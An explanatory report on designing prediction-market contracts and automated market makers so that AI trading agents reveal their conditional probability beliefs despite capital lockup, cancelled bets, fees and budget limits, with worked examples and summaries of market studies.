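# Designing market makers that elicit conditional beliefs from AI agents without capital distortions

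## Background: bets, market makers and conditional probabilities

In a prediction market, people trade shares whose value depends on a future event. In the simplest kind, a share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 30%. People have run such markets on elections, printer sales and the Oscars. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to research a question and act on the answer, now trade in them too.

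A market operator sometimes wants to know how likely event B is if event A happens. An AI agent that answers by betting has to put up money, which stays tied up until the market pays out. If A never happens, the market cancels the bet. Can the operator still expect the agent to bet according to its beliefs?

Suppose a government is considering a policy. Event A is that the government adopts it, which has probability a = 10%. Event B is that the country meets a stated target within a year. An agent believes that B has probability q = 70% if the policy is adopted, while the market's current price for B given A is x = 60 cents.

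### Who wants conditional forecasts from AI agents

Policymakers are obvious users of conditional forecasts, since many of their questions are conditional. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that regulators give a panel of AI forecasters inside access to every leading AI company. The panel would estimate the chance of disaster given that a company deploys its model, and a high enough estimate would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause. These questions need detailed wording. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI deploys GPT-7 with general access before June 1, 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 1, 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

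Conditional forecasts also avoid a problem with unconditional ones, which can change the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases. A separate forecast for each policy can stay correct whichever policy policymakers choose.

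Outside government, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that companies will ask AI forecasters how much a new project would earn, and that campaign consultants will ask about a candidate's chances if the campaign runs a particular ad. One trial forecast in the post took five minutes and cost $8. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial tool that already returns two forecasts for each question, one assuming the condition holds and one assuming it fails.

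These services ask the AI directly, without a market. Astral Codex Ten considers this an advantage because human traders in conditional markets exploit loose wording, while an AI with no money at stake can answer the question as the user meant it. That seems right for a single trusted forecaster. The case for a market is stronger when many agents, run by different people, hold different information, or when the operator has no reason to trust an agent's answer. Abaluck would use both, with market prices as one input to the AI forecasts.

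### From a price to a probability

Suppose a share that pays $1 if the government adopts the policy costs 8 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 10% expects to make 2 cents by buying it. The same trader would sell at 12 cents. Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*, say this is why people take the price to reflect traders' collective belief. But when traders disagree, "collective belief" could mean several things.

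Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that the price can be a poor guide to traders' average belief. Manski's traders are risk-neutral (they care only about expected profit), so each stakes their whole budget on one side. At a price of 33 cents, a buyer risks 33 cents a share and a seller risks 67, so the same budget buys twice as many shares as it sells. The market balances only if sellers outnumber buyers two to one. The price is therefore the 67th percentile of beliefs, which may be far from the average.

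Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that these are extreme traders. They modelled traders with logarithmic utility, who value every doubling of wealth equally. At price π, such a trader with wealth y and belief p buys y(p − π)/(π(1 − π)) shares, so demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price. If wealth and belief are unrelated, the price at which total purchases equal total sales is the average belief. If they are related, it is the average weighted by wealth. With other common degrees of risk aversion, the price typically stayed within about a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs were spread over ten points, and the gap widened as beliefs spread out.

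Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, to test whether events happen as often as prices imply. By Le's estimate, Kalshi's political contracts at 75 cents came true about 89% of the time, and its weather contracts at the same price about 69%. Le also fitted a slope that equals 1 when prices are accurate and exceeds 1 when they are too close to 50%. It averaged 0.99 in a contract's last hour and 1.32 more than a month before closing. Locked-up money could produce a pattern like that, but so could traders' errors or their taste for risk, and Le's descriptive results don't settle the cause.

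### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is an older way to elicit a probability, and it works with just one forecaster. This payment formula gives the forecaster the highest expected payment for reporting exactly what it believes.

Suppose an agent thinks an event has a 70% chance. The operator pays $1 minus the square of the agent's error, so a report of r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If the agent honestly reports 0.7, it expects to earn 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51, or 79 cents. If it reports 0.9, it expects 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19, or 75 cents, and it expects the same from a report of 0.5. The expected payment is 0.79 − (r − 0.7)², which is highest when the agent reports its actual belief.

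Many plausible payment formulas fail this test. If the operator paid r dollars when the event happened and 1 − r when it didn't, an agent who believed the event had probability 0.7 would expect 0.3 + 0.4r dollars and would maximize this by reporting r = 1.

Scoring rules work poorly for groups. With ten agents, the operator has to pay for ten answers, and there is no generally satisfactory way to merge them into one. A market produces a single number, but only if people trade.

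### Thin markets and the subsidised market maker

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) gives an extreme case of a market failing to pick up information. Only one trader knows anything about an event, and the others know that they don't, so nobody will take the other side of the bet. The problem also affects better-informed traders. Once they have hedged their risks, one trader can gain only if another loses, so a rational trader should be suspicious of anyone who wants to bet. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the lack of counterparties drives away potential counterparties.

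Thin markets are common even on a busy exchange. The median Kalshi market in Le's data had 47 trades, and sports accounted for two-thirds of all trades. Markets on conditional questions must be thinner still, if only because there are so many possible questions. Thirty yes-or-no events give 870 questions of the form "B if A" and over a billion joint outcomes.

An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price for every share on offer and trades at it, raising the price as agents buy and lowering it as they sell. A lone informed agent can therefore trade immediately, without waiting for another trader. Better-informed agents will on average win money from the program, so the operator has to subsidize it, in effect paying for their information. The subsidy also gives suspicious traders a reason to trade, since one trader's gain no longer has to be another's loss. It matters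 less where trade is heavy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) notes that Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book, a list of traders' own standing offers. A market on the effects of a policy that has only a 10% chance of being adopted is unlikely to attract that many traders.

Using one such program for conditional questions goes back to two papers by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's 2003 paper introduced the market scoring rule, which starts from a published set of probabilities. Any agent may replace them with its own, and at the end it receives the score of its own report minus the score of the report it replaced. The agent cannot affect the subtracted score, so honest reporting is optimal whenever it would be under an ordinary scoring rule. The payments add up to the last score minus the first, so the operator's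 total payment depends on how much the forecast improved and does not grow with the number of agents. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, then proved that under the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a conditional bet does not change the probability of its condition. For example, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday does not change the probability of rain on Monday. With three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule guarantees this.

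### Conditional probability and called-off bets

The conditional probability of B given A is the chance that both happen divided by the chance that A happens. In the policy example, the chance of adoption is 10% and the chance of both adopting the policy and meeting the target is 7%, so the probability of meeting the target given adoption is 7/10, or 70%.

An operator could calculate this conditional probability from two ordinary prices by dividing 7 cents by 10 cents, but any error in either price carries over into the ratio. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, studied bets on Kalshi that pay only if several sports results all come true. These bets were systematically priced higher than the product of the separate results' prices, and the excess grew with the number of results. A similar 10% markup on the 7-cent share would raise the operator's estimate from 70% to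 77%.

Even an accurate probability of B given A does not measure A's effect on B. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking the model Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages. The model's estimate was about 62% if the United States legislated a pause on training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and about 8% otherwise. It gave the legislation a 1.5% chance and reasoned that such a law would almost always come after some political shock, which would also make large damages more likely. The post's author thought this was a well-reasoned conditional forecast, but worse than useless to someone deciding whether to back the pause. A market that perfectly elicited the model's conditional beliefs would return the same 62%.

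The most direct way to bet on B given A is a called-off bet. The agent pays 60 cents now for a share that pays $1 if the government adopts the policy and the country meets the target. If the government doesn't adopt the policy, the agent gets the 60 cents back.

| What happens | Chance, as the agent sees it | Agent receives | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy adopted, target met | 7% | $1.00 | +$0.40 |
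| Policy adopted, target missed | 3% | $0 | −$0.60 |
| Policy not adopted | 90% | $0.60 back | $0 |

Voiding a bet means cancelling it because its condition failed, and markets differ in how much they refund and when. Settlement is when the market pays out, which for simplicity is always the end of the year here. The 60 cents is the agent's collateral, the deposit that covers its worst possible loss. An agent betting against the target would deposit 40 cents. The deposit stays in the market until settlement and can't back another bet or earn a return elsewhere, which is called capital lockup. In nine cases out of ten, the agent goes without 60 cents for a year and gets exactly 60 cents back.

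### The ideal benchmark

Lockup and voiding would not distort the trades of an ideal agent, one that is risk-neutral, ignores how its trade might affect later ones, can use as much money as it likes at no cost, and cannot influence whether A happens. Its expected profit on one called-off share is a(q − x), here 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.60), or 1 cent. Without the chance of voiding, the profit would be 10 cents, but its sign is the same for every a above zero. The agent therefore gains by buying whenever the price is below 70 cents and by selling whenever it is above. With an automated market maker, it buys until the price reaches 70 cents, and the operator can read its true belief from that price.

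A scoring rule that pays only if A happens works the same way. With the squared-error rule, the expected payment becomes 0.10 × (0.79 − (r − 0.7)²), which still peaks at r = 0.7. The agent's probability for A doesn't affect its best report, so an agent that gave the policy a 30% chance would also report 70%.

The refund weakens the incentive to report accurately. Under the scoring rule, a report that is 20 points off costs the agent 4 cents on average when A is certain and 0.4 cents when A has a 10% chance. The assumption of free capital therefore matters a lot, because the agent bears the cost of waiting whether or not A happens but is rewarded for accuracy only if A happens.

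Real agents depart from the ideal in each respect. Astral Codex Ten reports meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder doubted that the AI could do it again, but an agent with similar opportunities could earn more by investing 60 cents elsewhere than by leaving it in escrow for a year. A risk-averse agent stops buying before the price reaches its belief, because each additional share adds risk for a smaller gain. An agent that expects to trade again may do better by withholding part of what it knows. And if the government considers the price when deciding on the policy, a large enough bet can affect whether the policy passes.

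The benchmark also assumes that the agent can work out its best trade, and present agents sometimes can't. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports what its authors believe is the first experiment on whether AI agents trading in a prediction market pool what they know. As the setting grew more complex, the agents had more trouble reasoning about one another and the market became less efficient. The hardest setting was a version of the dirty-faces puzzle, a logic problem about what to infer from other people's behaviour. The agents fell short of the textbook prediction there, even though the puzzle's solution was almost certainly in their training data.

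## How locked capital and cancelled bets skew prices

In the policy example, an ideal agent buys the called-off share at 60 cents because it expects to gain 1 cent. If the agent could earn 5% a year elsewhere, leaving 60 cents in the market until the end of the year would cost it 3 cents in lost returns, so it wouldn't buy. The price would stay at 60 cents, although the agent believes the probability is 70%.

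### The no-trade band

The derivation below shows how far the price can be from an agent's belief before the agent trades. It is original to this report and uses only the definition of a called-off bet and a little algebra. It assumes a risk-neutral agent that requires a return of ρ on locked money over the holding period.

A buyer pays x for the share. It receives $1 with probability aq and gets its x back with probability 1 − a, so it expects to receive aq + (1 − a)x. Buying is worthwhile only if this is at least x(1 + ρ), which simplifies to

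x ≤ aq/(a + ρ).

A seller deposits 1 − x. It receives $1 with probability a(1 − q) and gets its deposit back with probability 1 − a. Selling is worthwhile only if the seller expects at least (1 − x)(1 + ρ), which simplifies to

x ≥ (aq + ρ)/(a + ρ).

At prices in between, the agent neither buys nor sells. This range is the no-trade band, and its width is ρ/(a + ρ). Here it is for an agent that believes q = 80% and requires ρ = 5%:

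| Probability of A | Agent buys at or below | Agent sells at or above | Width of band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $0.76 | $0.81 | $0.05 |
| 50% | $0.73 | $0.82 | $0.09 |
| 10% | $0.53 | $0.87 | $0.33 |

The width of the band depends only on ρ/a. Dividing the top and bottom of the buyer's formula by a gives x ≤ q/(1 + ρ/a), which is the formula for an ordinary bet with a required return of ρ/a. A called-off bet with a 10% chance of standing and a required return of 5% therefore has the same band as an ordinary bet with a required return of 50%.

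The band is also lopsided. When q = 80% and a = 10%, it extends from 27 points below the agent's belief to only 7 points above it, because buying a share near 80 cents ties up about four times as much money as selling it. If the market maker opens at 50 cents, an agent whose belief is 80% raises the price to 53 cents and stops. If it opens at 95 cents, the same agent sells until the price falls to 87 cents. The final price therefore depends on the opening price as well as the agent's belief.

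The operator can't reliably undo the skew, because ρ is private and differs from agent to agent. If it saw the agent buy up to 53 cents and knew both a and ρ, it could work back to the 80% belief. But if the agent required a return of only 2%, the same stopping price would imply a belief of 64%. If the agent, with its original required return, did not trade at 53 cents, its belief could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

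### What the refund rule does

When capital is free, ρ is zero and the band has no width, however unlikely A is. So refunding the purchase price doesn't by itself bias an agent's bets, although it makes each share less profitable.

A refund at a fixed value biases the price even when capital is free. Suppose the market pays 50 cents per share when the condition fails, regardless of what the holder paid. The fair price is then aq + (1 − a) × 0.50. With a = 10% and q = 80%, that is 8 + 45 = 53 cents, because the share is mostly a claim on the refund. (The match with the 53 cents in the table is a coincidence.) The rule's advantage is that every share is worth the same whoever holds it, and the exchange needn't record what each trader paid.

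An operator that knows a can solve for q, but small errors in the price or in a cause larger errors in q. If the price is 54 cents instead of 53, the estimate of q rises from 80% to 90%. If the price is 53 cents but the operator thinks a is 12% when it is really 10%, the estimate is 75% instead of 80%.

The market could instead refund the last price before the condition failed. If everyone expects that price to equal q, the fair price today is also q. But if traders expect a last price of 60 cents and the condition has a 10% chance of being met, an agent that believes 80% values the share at 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60, or 62 cents. Of that, 54 cents comes from a guess about what other traders will pay. Anyone who can influence the last trade can also influence the refund.

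The table assumes that everyone waits until the end of the year, but a market could return deposits as soon as the condition fails. Suppose that whenever the government doesn't adopt the policy, it announces this by the end of March. The agent then waits three months in 90% of cases and a year in the other 10%. Its average required return falls from 5% to about 1.6%, and the band at a = 10% narrows from 33 points to 14. Early refunds cost the operator nothing. But many conditions can only fail at their deadline, as when a government has until December 31 to act. An agent can try to leave early by reselling its share, but with a purchase-price refund, any profit stays locked up until it is settled whether A happened.

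### Fees, research costs, budgets and risk aversion

Fees widen the band if the exchange keeps them after cancelling a bet. An agent with free capital that pays a fee of f per share buys only if a(q − x) is more than f, so the price has to be more than f/a below its belief. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) explains that a Polymarket trader who accepts someone else's standing offer at price p pays a fee of c × p(1 − p) per share. Since November 20, 2026, Polymarket has set c at 0.01 or 0.05 depending on the subject, with no fee on geopolitics. At c = 0.05, the fee on a 60-cent share is 1.2 cents, more than the 1 cent the agent in the policy example expects to gain. For an agent that believes 80%, this fee alone would create a band from 79 to 81 cents on an ordinary bet and from 69 to 86 cents on a called-off bet with a = 10%. Refunding the fee on cancelled bets would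 restore the band of 79 to 81 cents.

Research costs the same whether or not the condition holds. The trial forecast that Astral Codex Ten described cost $8. Suppose similar research shows that a 60-cent share is worth 80 cents. On an ordinary question, the agent recovers the $8 by buying 40 shares. If the condition has a 10% chance of holding, it needs 400 shares to recover the $8 on average. An operator could run deeper markets on unlikely conditions, so that an agent can buy 400 shares without moving the price much. This needn't cost the operator more on average, since it also pays out only when the condition holds. But 400 shares at 60 cents tie up $240 for a year, which costs the agent $12 at 5% interest. The agent therefore loses money on average, and buying more shares would increase the loss.

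An agent with a small budget may run out of money before the price reaches its belief. In *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*, Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015) worked out where such an agent stops when it trades with an automated market maker and can't risk losing more than its budget in any outcome. They call a market budget additive if many small budgets have the same effect as one large one. For example, if $20 moves the price in a logarithmic market maker from 50 to 59 cents, another $20 from a second agent with the same belief moves it to 66 cents, where one agent with $40 would also have stopped. They proved that markets made of several independent questions, each with its own logarithmic rule, are budget additive. The quadratic rule, a market maker related to the squared-error scoring rule, isn't always budget additive.

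When a market has more than two outcomes, a budget-limited agent's best trade doesn't always move prices toward its belief, according to Devanur and colleagues' summary of *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012). Repeated trading may fix this. In simulations for *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025), prices converged for every budget tried, at a rate proportional to the size of the budget.

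None of these results includes the cost to the agent of having its money tied up, which is higher when its budget is tight. An agent that can't fund every good bet gives up its best alternative whenever it locks money away, so its ρ is the return on that alternative, which may be far above the interest on savings. At ρ = 20% and a = 10%, an agent that believes the probability is 80% buys only below 27 cents and sells only above 93 cents. The operator would learn almost nothing from the agents with the best opportunities elsewhere, who may well be the best forecasters.

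The chance that a bet will be cancelled doesn't change how much of it a risk-averse agent wants to buy, unless the agent's wealth depends on the events themselves. An agent with logarithmic utility and $1,000, facing a price of 60 cents and believing the probability is 70%, wants about 417 shares whether or not the bet might be cancelled, because a cancelled bet leaves its wealth unchanged. But suppose the agent's owner would be half as rich if the government adopted the policy and missed the target. With logarithmic utility, a dollar would then be worth twice as much to the owner, so the agent has a reason to bet against the target as insurance. If it believes q = 80%, it sells at any price above 67 cents. Refunds and interest can't remove this skew, because it doesn't come from locked capital.

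### Evidence from ordinary markets

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises the main earlier work on how locked capital skews the prices of ordinary bets. Antweiler (2012) pointed out that at a price of 20 cents, a buyer risks 20 cents and a seller risks 80. The same mispricing therefore gives the buyer a much better return, so buyers enter more readily and push low prices up. At high prices the opposite happens, which biases long-dated markets toward 50%. Page and Clemen (2013) found this pattern in more than 500,000 trades on the Intrade exchange. When a market had more than 100 days left, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points. It is hard to tell how much of this error came from lockup, because distant events differ from near ones in other ways too.

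Gebele and Matthes tried to separate the effect of locked capital on prices from the effect of traders' doubt by looking at events whose outcomes were almost certain. Polymarket ran a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months the "no" shares, which would pay $1 if he did not, cost around 96 cents. A trader who bought at that price would make about 4.2% by the time the market settled. Few traders can have thought there was a 4% chance of losing, so most of the 4-cent discount must be payment for something else, such as waiting.

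The study models a price as the expected payout multiplied by a discount factor D, which is 1 when settlement is immediate and shrinks as the wait gets longer. If the payout is nearly certain to be $1, the price is roughly D. Of the 323,342 markets Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025, 62,291 ran for at least two weeks and had enough trading and price data. The study then selected markets where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven daily snapshots in a row and excluded any that later reversed sharply, which left 36,349. About three-quarters of these used a conversion feature that reduces lockup, so the main estimates exclude them.

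A 92-cent share might be cheap because of lockup or because traders aren't sure of the outcome. To reduce the effect of doubt, Gebele and Matthes used only the prices close to the highest ones observed for each length of wait, where doubt should be smallest, and converted them to an annual return. The return was positive for every length of wait. It fell steeply as the wait increased to about 20 days, stayed fairly level, and then rose to a hump at around 230 to 260 days. Annualising partly explains the high returns for short waits. A share priced at 99.95 cents one day before settlement earns a twentieth of a cent, which is about 20% a year.

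They then checked whether this discount explains why long-dated prices look less accurate. Among shares priced at 90 cents or more, the gap between how often events happened and what the prices implied grew by about 1.7 points for every 100 days left until settlement. Dividing each price by the estimated discount factor should flatten that slope if lockup is the cause. The result depends on which prices count as nearly certain:

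| Prices used to estimate the discount | Average implied annual return | Fall in slope | Fall in slope, on events left out of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest only | 3.06% | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| Top 0.1% | 4.36% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Top 0.5% | 6.89% | 87.6% | 92.9% |

In the bottom row, the remaining slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But that row also uses the lowest prices, and Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any doubt left in the prices biases their estimated returns upward, so 48% is the safer figure. The check in the last column rules out the possibility that the discount merely describes the same events it is supposed to explain.

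The adjustment had a smaller effect on overall accuracy, improving the Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts) by less than 1% at every horizon. Most of the error in a long-dated forecast comes from real uncertainty, which no adjustment can remove. The squared gap between prices and observed frequencies, a narrower measure, shrank by about 1% for waits under 30 days and 20% for waits over 180 days.

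Polymarket lets anyone turn $1 into one "yes" share and one "no" share, or merge the pair back into $1. If "no" cost 96 cents and "yes" cost 1 cent, a trader could buy both for 97 cents and immediately redeem them for $1. The two prices therefore have to add up to about $1, so a discount on one side raises the price of the other by about the same amount. In the Jesus market, "no" can trade at 96 cents only if someone is willing to pay about 4 cents for a "yes" share that is almost certainly worthless.

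The no-trade band describes this situation well. In an ordinary bet on an event with no chance of happening, an agent that requires a 4.2% return sells "yes" shares at 4 cents or more and doesn't trade below that. The price can therefore sit anywhere from 0 to 4 cents, and it reaches 4 only if people keep buying the long shot. The band also limits where an operator can correct prices by dividing them by D. This works for shares near $1 but not for a conditional price in the middle of the range. If both sides cost 50 cents and D is 0.96, for example, the correction would give "yes" and "no" a 52% chance each, for a total of 104%.

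Demand for long shots may cause some of the price distortion attributed to lockup. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. In markets about a single person or company, traders who accepted standing offers overpaid for "yes" shares at every price level. Lockup can't explain the overpayment at 50 cents, where buyers and sellers tie up the same amount. This optimism makes "no" shares cheap, which in markets on unlikely events would look much like a settlement discount. But it probably doesn't explain why the discount grows with the time to settlement.

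### Freeing capital by converting baskets of "no" shares

Gebele and Matthes set aside a Polymarket feature called negRisk, short for negative risk, in their main estimates. It applies to events with several outcomes of which exactly one will happen, such as an election with three candidates. Each candidate has "yes" and "no" shares. Suppose an agent holds one "no" share on each of the first two candidates. At most one of them can win, so at least one of the two shares will pay $1. The other also pays $1 if the third candidate wins. The pair is therefore worth exactly $1 plus a "yes" share on the third candidate, and Polymarket lets the agent make that exchange immediately.

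In general, if S is a set of m outcomes, then

sum of "no" shares on the outcomes in S = (m − 1) dollars + sum of "yes" shares on all the other outcomes.

The proof has two cases. If the winner is outside S, the m "no" shares pay m dollars, which equals m − 1 dollars plus one winning "yes" share. If the winner is in S, one "no" share pays nothing and the rest pay m − 1 dollars in total, which equals the right side because every "yes" share there is worthless. Converting a single "no" share frees no cash, since m − 1 is then zero. Polymarket still allows that exchange, but the trader receives only the "yes" shares on the other outcomes.

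Conversion spreads the discount on one share over the whole basket. Suppose four of five candidates have almost no chance. If D is 0.96, a "no" share on one of them would cost 96 cents in an ordinary market. With conversion, the four "no" shares become $3 in cash plus one nearly certain "yes" share worth 96 cents, or $3.96 in total, so each costs about 99 cents. Consistent with this, Gebele and Matthes found that the highest prices in negRisk markets stayed closer to $1 than those in other markets at most horizons, and that events with six to eight outcomes were generally closer than events with three to five. This ordering was clearest at medium and long horizons, where the discount is largest.

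Fees can undo much of this. In the five-candidate example, a 1% conversion fee lowers the price from 99 cents to 98, doubling the discount. The fee is the same whether settlement is a week or a year away, so it matters most when the wait is short.

This is the best evidence that releasing capital brings prices closer to beliefs, because the identity is exact and both kinds of market run on the same exchange. But capital can be released this way only when the agent holds bets that can't all lose at once, so an agent with a single called-off bet has nothing to convert.

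### Paying interest on locked money

Another approach is to pay the agent a return on its deposit. Kalshi began paying 4.05% a year on cash and open positions in October 2024. It now pays 3.50% to customers whose monthly balance averages at least $250. In early 2026, Polymarket paid a 4% reward on positions in 13 long-running markets, including several on the 2028 presidential election. It said the aim was to keep long-term prices accurate.

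If the market pays interest at rate i on a deposit, ρ − i replaces ρ in the formulas for the no-trade band. For an agent that requires 5% and receives 3.5%, the difference is 1.5 points, which makes the band on an ordinary bet less than 2 points wide. On a called-off bet with a = 10%, the band is still 13 points wide, so an agent that believes 80% doesn't trade between 70 and 83 cents. An operator that asks about unlikely conditions therefore has to pay interest much closer to agents' required returns than an ordinary exchange does.

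Both exchanges calculate interest on the market value of a position, not on what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents. The trader has $500 tied up but earns interest on $250.

Gebele and Matthes found that shares in nearly certain outcomes traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than comparable shares did on Polymarket, and that the discount grew less with the length of the wait, as it should if interest offsets the cost of waiting. But the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees, topics, liquidity and settlement procedures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of interest. Gebele and Matthes also point out a possible side effect of Polymarket's reward. A trader who holds both "yes" and "no" in an eligible market earns 4% with no risk from the event. Traders could then demand at least that return in every other market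 on the exchange, which would widen the discount there. Gebele and Matthes don't yet see clear signs of this in the data.

Maresca ran controlled trading sessions in which ten AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each received $10,000 and traded shares in one event over ten rounds. The event's true probability was 5% or 95%, and each agent saw a private sample of 200 random draws from it. The event settled after either four days or two years. The agents could also put money into a safe asset earning 4% a year or a risky one earning 10% on average. In half of the sessions, positions in the market earned 4% interest. Maresca ran 100 sessions for each of the four combinations of settlement time and interest.

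Without interest, agents in two-year markets finished with 17% of their wealth in the market, compared with 75% in four-day markets. Prices were affected much less, with the average error rising from 2.0 to 2.8 points. Antweiler's model, extended to fit the experiment, predicted a bias of about 6 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the extra error and raised the share of wealth in the market to 62%.

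To explain why prices held up when most of the money left, Maresca suggests that earlier studies overstated the effect of lockup, since the experiment held information constant and real markets on distant events don't. The design probably also helped, because all ten agents had good information and traded directly with one another, so a single trade between two of them could put the price near the truth. The gap between beliefs and prices still widened over the rounds as agents became less willing to commit money. A subsidised market maker moves its price only as far as agents pay to move it, so a similar withdrawal of capital could distort prices more there. Maresca also dropped agents with low risk tolerance after pilot runs because they rarely traded, so the experiment understates how many agents would stay away.

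### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how lockup affects called-off bets or other conditional markets. All of the evidence above comes from ordinary markets. The closest study to a direct test is Moshrefi's, which found that combined sports bets were overpriced even though prices for individual games were accurate in the middle of a market's life. Lockup is an unlikely cause because sports bets settle quickly, and accurate prices for single events evidently don't guarantee accurate prices for linked ones. Lockup also doesn't explain some of the errors in ordinary markets. It pushes prices toward 50%, but short-dated weather prices in Le's data were too extreme.

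Gebele and Matthes estimated that shares nearly certain to pay out return an average of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. If agents required the same returns on a called-off bet that settles in a year, the formulas would give a no-trade band 3 to 6 points wide when the condition is certain and 23 to 41 points wide when it has a 10% chance.

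## Choosing the contract: called-off bets or shares in joint outcomes

A called-off bet ties up its full price in dollars however unlikely its condition is, which is why the no-trade band can be so wide. Hanson warned in 2003 that demanding cash for every bet would greatly discourage bets on small parts of the range of possibilities, which tie up about as much money as other bets but can win much less. An operator can elicit the same conditional belief with contracts that need less cash.

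### Three contracts for one question

The called-off share in the policy example costs 60 cents, which the agent gets back if the government doesn't adopt the policy.

Joint-outcome shares have no refund. The market lists one share for each combination of A and B, and each share pays $1 if its combination happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose the market puts the chance of meeting the target at 40% without the policy:

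| Share | Price |
| --- | --- |
| Policy adopted, target met ("A and B") | $0.06 |
| Policy adopted, target missed ("A and not B") | $0.04 |
| Policy not adopted, target met | $0.36 |
| Policy not adopted, target missed | $0.54 |

The operator can read the conditional probability from these prices. On a web page about whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make war more likely, Hanson describes it as an exchange rate. An "A and B" share and an "A and not B" share together cost 10 cents and pay $1 whenever A happens. The "A and B" share alone costs 6 cents, so it trades for 0.6 of the pair, and the market's probability of B given A is 60%.

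With split-and-merge tokens, an agent gives the market $1 and receives an A-token, which pays $1 if A happens, and a not-A token, which pays $1 if it doesn't. The agent can then split the A-token into an "A and B" token and an "A and not B" token. Anyone who holds both tokens from a split can merge them back into the $1 or the A-token they came from. The "A and B" and "A and not B" tokens pay exactly what joint-outcome shares pay, but the agent can also use the A-token as money, which matters most for the no-trade band.

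### Rebuilding a called-off bet from joint shares

A called-off share at price x pays the same as one "A and B" share plus x "not A" shares. (A "not A" share is simply the last two shares in the table held together.) At x = 60 cents:

| What happens | One "A and B" share | 0.6 "not A" shares | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy adopted, target met | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Policy adopted, target missed | $0 | $0 | $0 |
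| Policy not adopted | $0 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The cost is also the same if prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The "A and B" share then costs ax and each "not A" share costs 1 − a, so the bundle costs ax + x(1 − a) = x, which is 6 cents plus 54 cents in the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* uses the same pair of bets to build a conditional bet in an argument about how people should update their beliefs.

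If prices aren't coherent, a trader can profit from the difference. For example, if a 10% markup raises the "A and B" share to 6.6 cents, the bundle costs 60.6 cents. A trader could then buy the called-off share for 60 cents, sell the bundle, and keep 0.6 cents whatever happens, as long as the market accepts the called-off share as collateral for the shares sold.

An agent that holds the bundle until settlement has the same no-trade band as with the called-off share, because the price and payoffs are the same. But 54 of the bundle's 60 cents pay for the "not A" shares, which only provide the refund, and the agent can skip them. If it believes the probability of B given A is 70%, the "A and B" share alone is worth 7 cents to it and costs 6. It expects to make the same 1 cent as on the called-off share with a tenth of the money, a return of 17% instead of 1.7%. An agent that requires a 5% return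 would buy the "A and B" share until the conditional price reached 67 cents, however unlikely A was, but would buy the called-off share only up to 47 cents.

The drawback is that the agent is now also betting that A happens. If it thinks the government has only an 8% chance of adopting the policy, the "A and B" share is worth 5.6 cents to it, so it won't pay 6 cents. The operator then doesn't learn that the agent still puts the probability of B given A at 70%.

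### Taking a profit before A is decided

Called-off bets also make it hard to withdraw the profit from a successful trade. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey 2025) gives an example. (Futarchy is a proposal to let conditional markets guide decisions.) A trader buys 100 called-off shares at 50 cents, paying €50. Other traders come to agree, the price rises to 75 cents, and the trader sells for €75. If A then fails, the market has to cancel both trades, which erases the €25 profit. The trader therefore can't withdraw the €25 until it is known whether A happened. The market could release the original €50, which the trader is owed either way, though Bailey notes that this takes a smarter implementation than the usual one.

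The same trades with joint shares go like this:

| Step | "A and B" shares | "A and not B" shares | "Not A" shares | Net cash paid in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy 100 "A and B" and 50 "not A" | 100 | 0 | 50 | €50 |
| Buy 100 "A and not B" and 25 "not A" | 100 | 100 | 75 | €75 |
| Redeem 75 complete sets at €1 each | 25 | 25 | 0 | €0 |

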